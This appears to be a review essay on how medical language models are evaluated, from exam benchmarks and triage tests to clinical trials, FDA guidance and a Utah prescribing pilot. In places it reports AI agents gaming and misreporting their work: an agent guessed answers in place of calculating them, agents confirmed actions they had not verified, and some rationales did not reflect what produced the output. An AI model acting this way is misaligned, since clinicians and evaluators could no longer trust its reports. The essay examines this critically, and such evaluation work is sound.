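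The physicians' ratings also have weaknesses. The raters agreed poorly on individual responses, although all 12 ranked the general models above the clinical tools on average. The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content, but the study included 100 responses from each and could easily have missed a rare but serious danger. The queries came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a general-purpose model, so the sample may over-represent questions that such models answer well. The raters also judged each response as a whole and did not assess the steps behind it.

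*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) describes a broader set of tests. With help from 29 clinicians, the researchers listed 121 healthcare tasks, from suggesting diagnoses to assigning billing codes, and assembled 37 benchmarks to cover the main types. They tested nine models, all now outdated.

| Type of work | Range of model scores (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
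| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 |

These figures don't show that models write notes better than they make decisions, because the benchmarks use different marking methods. Three language models graded the free-text responses, while other tasks required an exact match. The graders agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with one another, but both levels of agreement were modest (0.47 and 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

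Exam-style questions, including MedQA, did not fully capture the differences between models. The MedHELM paper also criticises HealthBench for rewarding exhaustive, cautious replies and for leaving out the back-and-forth that clinicians expect from an assistant.

### Revising a judgement when new facts arrive

Script concordance tests, which medical schools have used for decades, measure how a new fact changes a judgement. Suppose a doctor suspects a blood clot in a patient's lung, then learns that the patient has just taken a long flight. She rates how this changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

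There is no single right answer, so examiners compare her rating with those of an expert panel. In the usual method, the panel's most popular rating earns full marks, and the others earn partial marks in proportion to the number of experts who chose them. If six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, then +1 scores 1, +2 scores 0.5 and 0 scores about 0.17.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* introduced 750 such questions for testing language models, with results from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians for comparison. McCoy and colleagues tested ten models in the published version (2025), which PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises. OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%, and DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5%. The reasoning models matched or beat students on several examinations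 but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

The models chose extreme ratings too often and failed to recognise when a new fact should change nothing. PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible. That explanation fits the low scores of DeepSeek R1 and o1-preview, but o3, also a reasoning model, scored highest.

These tests come closer to measuring reasoning than diagnosis questions do, because weighing a new finding is an intermediate step. But they still score only the rating, which a model could reach for the wrong reasons, as some of the paediatric trainees did. The ten models did not include the strongest ones of late 2026.

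A study of 21 models found a similar weakness early in the diagnostic process. According to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, the models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had complete information. But more than 80% of the time, they failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should consider before test results are available.

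The model had more information when it gave the final diagnosis than when it wrote the list, so this result may be weaker evidence of right answers without sound reasoning than it appears. The standard for the list may also have been strict. HealthDay (2026) explains that researchers led by Arya Rao plotted accuracy at five stages of reasoning as a five-sided shape and used its area as an overall score. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports scores of 64% to 78%. If perfect accuracy at every stage gives 100%, a model could not reach 78% with less than 45% accuracy on differentials. The 80% failure rate therefore probably includes many lists that were partly correct.

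### Deciding how urgently a patient needs care

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health tool for consumers, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test with 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, for 960 responses in total. The tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It correctly identified classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but for diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and impending respiratory failure, it recommended medical evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

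Some versions added a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the remark multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by 11.7, but the size of the effect is very uncertain (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The changes were usually towards less urgent care. If 5% of recommendations would have changed without the remark, adding it would raise that share to about 38%.

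The test scored recommendations, not reasoning, but the added remark works like a planted hint. A relative's opinion can be relevant, since the relative may know how the patient usually looks, but it shouldn't outweigh signs of an emergency. The 16 versions of each case are not independent, so the 52% is based on far fewer distinct emergencies than a reader might assume from the 960 responses.

### Members of the public using a model

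*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who use a model benefit from its medical knowledge. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios and asked what kind of care each scenario called for and which conditions might explain the symptoms. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

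| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People who used their normal sources were better at naming a relevant condition than those who used a model, and about as good at choosing the level of care. The models failed to mention a relevant condition in about a quarter to a third of conversations, often because users left out symptoms. Users also failed to include many of the models' correct suggestions in their answers.

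The models made mistakes too. Two users described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also tested directly whether exam scores predict performance, by scoring each model on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. These scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the model. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the MedQA questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. With only three models and ten scenarios, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but it shows that a MedQA score can't be treated as an estimate of how well users will do.

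This failure concerns communication more than reasoning. A model could reason perfectly from what a user typed and still miss a symptom the user left out, whereas a doctor would ask about it. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

### Simulated patients and hospital data

Testing models with people is slow, so many developers use language models to play the patients. When Bean and colleagues did this, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than real users did. The simulated users' results for each scenario did not predict real users' success in naming conditions and only weakly predicted their choice of care.

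Two newer benchmarks rely on simulated conversations, so the same doubt applies to them. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested ten models in 12,000 conversations. The best reliably escalated clear emergencies but fell short on triage and sometimes confirmed actions they had not verified. *TeleMedBench* (2026) covers a whole online consultation, including orders, referrals and notes. Models that scored well on clinical decisions still failed most consultations because they made inaccurate statements to patients, omitted necessary actions or took inappropriate ones, and produced faulty documentation. Models that asked more questions and wrote longer replies covered more of the necessary medicine but also made more misleading or potentially harmful statements.

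*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tests agents, which are models that can use tools and take many steps on their own, on real patient data instead of conversations. Its 75 tasks include correcting X-ray reports, finding tumours on microscope slides and searching patient databases. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% of them, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed 50.7%. Opus and Sonnet each passed nine of the ten tasks on selecting tumour areas, but no agent passed more than three of ten on CT scans or two of ten on MRI.

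A success rate of 57.3% cannot be compared directly with 95% on MedQA, because some tasks combine several questions and require every answer to be right. An agent that answers 95% of single questions correctly would get all five right in a five-question task about 77% of the time. Combining questions also makes it harder to succeed through flawed reasoning. At the 61% success rate estimated from the image quiz, flawed reasoning would get all five right about 8% of the time.

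The score still depends on the outcome, not the steps. In one task with 51 questions, Claude Opus 5 skipped 24 calculations and filled in the most common answers from the training examples. The marking program would have accepted any guess that happened to be right, and only reading the agent's work revealed that it had guessed.

### Open-ended cases where models beat physicians

Other studies found that models did better than physicians when no answer options were given. The study of o1-preview that reported near-perfect documentation scores has since appeared in *Science* with further experiments. The model included the correct diagnosis in its list for 78.3% of 143 difficult published cases and put it first in 52%, according to epocrates. In a test on real emergency patients, it gave an exact or very close diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 50% and 55% for two physicians, according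 to Smithsonian Magazine.

The emergency cases are stronger evidence than the published cases, which a model may have seen during training. They also show that success is not limited to tidy exam questions. However, the comparison involved only two physicians, and the model did not have to examine anyone or decide what to ask. Narang notes in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that the results do not suggest AI systems are ready to practise.

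How much a model outperforms physicians depends heavily on the conditions under which the physicians are tested. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, which combines several AI agents, diagnosed 85% of 304 published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 19.9%. But as The Stack points out, the physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues. In a study of Google's AMIE on more than 300 published cases, the physicians had more information than the model. They had test results, while AMIE had only the patient's history. NEJM Journal Watch reports that AMIE was still better than unassisted physicians at listing the correct diagnosis.

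These studies make it hard to argue that models merely recognise the right option in a list. But the studies mostly score the diagnosis, so they don't show how often the reasoning behind a correct diagnosis contained a mistake.

### Trials with clinicians and patients

A model can also help a clinician who remains in charge. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a model. Students with the model chose the correct leading diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. This result measures correct diagnoses, not the diagnostic reasoning mentioned in the title, and a student can copy the model's diagnosis without understanding it.

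Results for qualified doctors vary more. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* describes earlier evidence from realistic settings as limited and mixed. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists who used AMIE made fewer errors overall and produced assessments that reviewers preferred. In 6.5% of AMIE's responses, the cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, such as a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not mention. They usually caught these errors.

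The largest trial took place in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya in 2025. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes as they typed and warn them of possible mistakes. One clinician told WNYC that it had prompted her to refer a baby with a heart defect whom she would otherwise have sent home. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool, and *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the results for their 9,691 patients.

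Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ranged from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial therefore neither showed a benefit nor ruled out a worthwhile one. It found no sign that the tool caused serious harm.

The clinicians' work did improve. According to epocrates, reviewers who did not know which group a record came from found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* also reports better decisions without a significant change in short-term outcomes. Most patients in primary care recover within two weeks whatever the clinician decides, so better decisions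 may have little effect on short-term outcomes. Even so, the trial is a reason not to assume that better-looking clinical work leads to healthier patients.

### Whether flawed steps predict harm

An earlier review of the Kenyan system shows how poorly one measure of quality can predict another. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians examined 1,469 records from 2024 and judged that the model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 1,455 of them, or 99%. Yet they found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, at least 101 of which must have been among those 1,455. In 67 cases, the harmful recommendation reached the final notes. The tool also helped clinicians fully remove a risk from their own notes in 118 encounters.

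Measuring agreement with guidelines, like measuring agreement with an answer key, evidently missed most of the harm. It is unclear whether checking the reasoning would have caught it, because the reviewers did not report whether the harmful recommendations were based on worse reasoning.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) argues that a plausible conclusion based on an unsupported observation is more dangerous than an obvious error. This is reasonable, since a doctor is more likely to catch the obvious error, but the paper does not measure this. The study of oncology notes linked reasoning errors to worse recommendations but did not track patient outcomes.

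*MedCTA* (2026) compares reasoning with outcomes more directly, but the outcome it measures is final-answer accuracy. Across the models it tested, scores for using evidence and summarising it correlated strongly with accuracy, while scores for individual steps correlated only moderately. Clinicians who reviewed 144 attempts gave the reasoning an average of 28.5 out of 100. If reasoning scores rise and fall with accuracy, they may add little when someone is choosing between models, but they could still identify which of a model's correct answers are unsafe to rely on.

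None of these studies shows that the quality of a model's steps predicts harm to patients better than its accuracy does. Few studies could, because researchers seldom measure harm. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) cites a review of 43 studies of AI agents in healthcare, which found that most used simulations or laboratory settings and rarely reported clinical outcomes or safety. A set of records like the Kenyan one would allow a first test if it included the model's explanations. Physicians could grade the conclusion and the steps in each record separately, and other physicians could judge the harm without seeing those grades. The researchers could then compare how many of the harmful recommendations had received low grades for their conclusions and how many for their steps.

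## How benchmark scores should count in decisions on clinical use

Hospitals and regulators have to decide on medical AI now, before anyone has established how well flawed reasoning steps predict harm. Their advisers disagree about how much a benchmark score should count. Some treat it as an entry requirement, some want experts to evaluate the reasoning before a system is used, and some put most weight on results in supervised practice. Most combine these views to some degree.

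### An entry requirement, an audit or a track record

Yang and colleagues treat the MedQA score as an entry requirement, suggesting that a model below 60% may not merit clinical evaluation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is considering a more elaborate version. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. The approach resembles the way doctors qualify. As Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a developer would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical settings, because benchmarks may miss problems with users, workflow or patient populations.

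FDA would test the finished product, including its prompts, searches and safeguards, not just the underlying model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) also reports that FDA names contamination, saturation and lack of representativeness as problems with public benchmarks. A hospital tool built on GPT-5 therefore could not rely on GPT-5's MedQA score.

In *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026) argue for evaluating reasoning directly because a model that reaches the right diagnosis by pattern matching can fail without warning on an atypical patient or a case with missing data. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* makes a milder proposal, which is to assess the decision and the patient's outcome together with the quality and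 coherence of the reasoning that clinicians see.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers get devices authorised, wants developers to gather much of the evidence after release. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a model on one population, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. The consultancy has an interest in this position, since its clients would spend less before their first sale. But its point about versions is good, because the supplier of the underlying model can change it after the study ends.

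The comparison with drugs whose mechanism is unknown only partly supports this view. Doctors could trust those drugs because trials had tested them in defined groups of patients and every tablet contained the same ingredient. A hospital cannot assume that next year's model will be the same as the one it tested. The comparison supports running a controlled trial more than it supports releasing a system and observing the results.

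### Can a doctor catch the error by reading the explanation?

A doctor's review reduces harm only if the doctor notices bad recommendations:

errors that reach patients = errors made × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a system makes 50 serious errors in 1,000 recommendations. Five reach patients if doctors catch 90% of them, and 30 do if doctors catch 40%. Someone who expects doctors to catch 90% can accept a system with a good benchmark score and rely on doctors to correct it, while someone who expects 40% needs much stronger evidence about the system itself.

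The studies described so far give mixed evidence on whether clinicians catch AI errors. Cardiologists using AMIE usually caught its hallucinations. In the Kenyan review, however, 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations reached the final notes, which suggests that clinicians stopped only about 42% of them. This figure could understate their vigilance, since some may have planned the same treatment before they saw the advice.

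Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Agha and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone outscored them by 16%. The physicians may have used the tool badly or distrusted it.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a plausible but wrong explanation. To isolate it, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to see the same wrong recommendation with or without a persuasive explanation, and compare how many accepted it. They would need to do the same with correct recommendations, because an explanation that made doctors reject everything would not help. An explanation could make doctors less likely to accept a wrong recommendation by giving them claims to check, or more likely by giving them reasons to agree.

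The type of flaw probably matters a great deal. A doctor can check an invented blood result against the record in seconds, but if the explanation leaves out a drug interaction, she has to think of it herself. Omissions were also hard for automatic verifiers to detect.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss something because the computer did not prompt them, and it gets worse when a decision is urgent. Organisations that represent healthcare providers also seem reluctant to depend on doctors as the safeguard. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they are lobbying FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped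 to evaluate their tools, though the dispute is also about who pays when something goes wrong.

### Will the next patients resemble the tested ones?

A benchmark score and a good record in practice are both limited because they describe past cases. If future patients differ, a flawed step in the system's reasoning can show in advance where it will fail, as the omitted factor of 0.85 did.

A record also has to cover many patients before it provides much evidence about rare harms. If a system seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a hospital needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The hospital then has to recognise that the system caused the harm. When the supplier changes the model, some of that evidence no longer applies.

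Reading a model's reasoning also has limits, since it would not have shown that members of the public leave out symptoms when they type their questions.

How much each kind of evidence should count therefore depends on the type of error. Monitoring works well for errors that show up quickly and do little lasting damage. The case for examining the reasoning before use is strongest when errors are rare, delayed or irreversible, because monitoring handles these badly.

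### What US rules say about the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, software for health professionals can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as test results and guidelines, and must support a professional's decision without replacing her judgement. It must also be intended to let her "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

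The criteria come from a statute, and FDA's guidance of January 29, 2026 gives the agency's current, non-binding interpretation. FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by describing in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used and which patients it is for. The software should also show the facts it relied on for each patient and flag missing information. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify either.

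One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatments for kidney failure. It names the guideline, shows how the patient's details match the criteria and indicates any missing data, so a doctor can see the rule that produced the list.

A language model can display the same kind of text without having used the rule, as the hint experiments showed. In that case the doctor reviews an argument for the recommendation and may never see what the model based it on.

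FDA's guidance leaves the legal meaning of "basis" open to two readings. It could mean the guideline, the patient's data and the link between them, which a doctor can check even when the model reached its answer some other way. It could also mean whatever produced the recommendation, which an unfaithful rationale does not reveal. FDA supports the second reading to some extent when it says that professionals should be able to understand how the logic was applied to the patient, but its recommendations for meeting the criterion include no test of whether the rationale is faithful.

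Software that fails the criterion would be a device subject to FDA oversight, and its developer might need authorisation before selling it. The practical risk is that software with unfaithful explanations is treated as exempt from that oversight because the explanations look reviewable.

That risk matters more now that FDA has relaxed its 2022 guidance on software that gives a single recommendation. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements on such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A doctor who sees one option has no ranked alternatives to compare it with, so she depends more on the explanation.

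Developers can avoid much of the problem by having an ordinary program apply the dosing rule and using the language model only to collect the inputs and present the result. The displayed rule is then the actual basis for the dose. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a device that the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. A doctor still has to check that the model passed the right values to the protocol.

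For generative AI that does count as a device, FDA's discussion paper ranks risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. In the examples that Innolitics reports, hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk and adjusting a patient's insulin is high-risk. The proposed benchmarks cover ten areas, including premature closure and dosing by weight and kidney function. Clinical confirmation could range from testing on past records to a prospective trial, and could include shadow deployment, in which the software runs during normal work without affecting care.

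FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists repeated benchmarking and clinicians' review of sampled cases among the options. Lenz notes that FDA has suggested this kind of trade-off for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. FDA's paper received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

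### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is already gathering evidence through staged supervision in a pilot that began on October 5, 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

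The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants Nolla relief from certain state rules for 12 months and states that the relief is not an endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla must report to the state, and outside auditors vetted by the office can receive de-identified data.

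The stages can support only modest claims about safety. If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. If she has still found none after 500, the rate could be as high as about 0.6%. Both figures assume that she notices every error, which is doubtful when she sees the AI's choice before making her own. The evidence would be better if physicians chose a treatment first and then compared it with the AI's.

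Sampling is weaker at catching a problem that appears later. Suppose an update makes 2% of prescriptions wrong and the physician checks 20 a week. One week's sample has a 33% chance of containing at least one wrong prescription, and the chance reaches 80% after four weeks of sampling.

The pilot could also miss correct prescriptions based on flawed reasoning. An AI that mistook rosacea for acne might still choose azelaic acid, which treats both. A physician who checked only the prescription would approve it, but the same mistake could lead the AI to prescribe the next patient a cream that irritates her skin. Recording separately whether the AI identified the condition correctly and whether the prescription was acceptable would expose such errors.

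Acne is a sensible place to start because skin treatments seldom cause serious harm and patients can see whether they work. For the same reasons, success with acne would be weak evidence that an AI could safely start someone on insulin.

### Proposals for testing the process

*How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, *PLOS Medicine*, 2026) proposes scoring the whole course of an agent's work. The score would reflect whether each action made sense at that point, whether the agent avoided unsafe steps such as recommending a drug without checking contraindications, and whether it avoided unnecessary tests and costs. The paper argues that a correct diagnosis reached through excessive or badly ordered procedures is not equivalent to one reached efficiently and in line with guidelines.

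Panels of clinicians would define an acceptable range of practice for each case, drawing on guidelines, simulated encounters and records of real care, so agents would not all have to follow the same sequence of steps. A patient with abdominal pain might reasonably have an ultrasound or a CT scan first, but not surgery before either.

Scoring actions has an advantage over scoring explanations because a log shows whether an agent checked a patient's allergies before prescribing, however it later describes its reasoning. The log does not show whether the agent used the result, so a tester would also have to change the allergy and see whether the prescription changed. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues have not built such a benchmark, which they expect to be expensive. They also warn that agents could learn to score well without becoming more useful.

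Agha and colleagues are testing REACT-AI, a 13-part scale for grading written reasoning. The scale describes what a response at each level looks like, so graders match a response to a description instead of forming a general impression. It measures the quality of the stated reasoning, and they say it does not measure faithfulness.

The protocol, published in September 2026, has no results yet. Six models will each answer with and without extended reasoning, which gives 12 conditions. In the calibration phase, each condition will produce three responses to each of five urgent-care cases, for 180 responses. Human experts and model judges will both grade them, and no model may grade responses from its own model family. If the model judges pass calibration, they will grade another 3,600 responses to 100 new cases. Human graders would need 900 to 1,200 hours to do this, at the 15 to 20 minutes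 per response that Agha and colleagues estimate.

The judges must reach a weighted kappa of at least 0.60 with the human graders and an intraclass correlation above 0.75. Agha and colleagues rightly rejected ordinary correlation as the test, because a judge that scored every response one point too high would correlate perfectly with the experts despite being wrong every time.

The 0.60 threshold may be hard to meet, since clinicians using the original REACT scale, which was designed for people, reached a weighted kappa of only 0.56 with one another. Five cases are also little evidence that a judge can be trusted on 100 others. Results are due in winter 2027 and will describe model versions fixed in June 2026, so a buyer will be able to use the scale but probably not the rankings.

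Medmarks is open and available now, so a hospital can run the benchmarks closest to its intended use on the system it is considering. The choice of benchmark matters because a model's rank can change with the type of task. In results from Warner and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first of 71 model configurations on the part with checkable answers, but eighth of the 12 models listed for open-ended tasks. GPT-5.2 ranked fifth on the checkable part and first on the open-ended tasks.

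The grading could explain some of that reversal. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was one of the two judges for almost all the open-ended tasks, and Agha and colleagues cite evidence that models give higher scores to models from their own family, by as much as ten points on one medical benchmark. But a Google model was the second judge on many of the tasks, and Gemini still ranked eighth, so this bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

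### What a buyer would need to know about one use

Suppose a hospital wants a system that reads a patient's record and drafts a discharge medication plan for a doctor to edit and sign. The FDA lists a similar program, which drafts treatment plans for people with cognitive impairment, as an example of software it would not focus on regulating if the other criteria are met. Much of the checking could therefore fall to the hospital.

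| Claim the hospital needs | Evidence that could support it | What a high MedQA score adds |
|---|---|---|
| The system knows common drugs, doses and contraindications | Exam questions, plus questions on current guidelines and the hospital's own drug list | A good deal |
| It reads the hospital's records correctly | Extracted values compared with real notes, item by item | Little, since exam questions supply the facts |
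| It calculates doses correctly | Each step marked, with cases on both sides of every dose threshold | Little |
| Its acceptable plans rest on sound reasons | Physicians' audit of a random sample of acceptable plans | Almost nothing |
| Its plans depend on the patient's data | Re-runs with a changed allergy, kidney result or earlier plan | Almost nothing |
| Doctors catch its bad plans | An experiment with planted errors and a normal workload | Nothing |
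| It works on the hospital's wards | Shadow deployment | Nothing |
| Patients do at least as well with it | A controlled trial that records drug reactions and readmissions | Nothing |
| It stays safe after an update | The same tests repeated, plus regular review of sampled plans | A warning if the score drops sharply |

The hospital can combine some of these results. Suppose physicians audit draft plans from the shadow deployment and find a serious error in 2% of them. The hospital then plants serious errors in 50 other drafts, in a test environment where no patient is at risk, and its doctors catch 40. If they did as well in practice, four plans in every 1,000 would reach a patient with a serious error. With only 50 planted errors, the true share caught could be from about 67% to 89%, so between two and seven plans in every 1,000 could reach a patient with a serious error.

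A hospital considering a system would compare the rate of serious errors in the system's plans with the rate in plans its doctors write unaided, with the same physicians measuring both in the same way. Suppose the system's rate is between two and ten in 1,000. If the doctors' rate is ten, the system looks worth a controlled trial. If it is two, the hospital has good reason to wait, even if the system scored 97% on MedQA.
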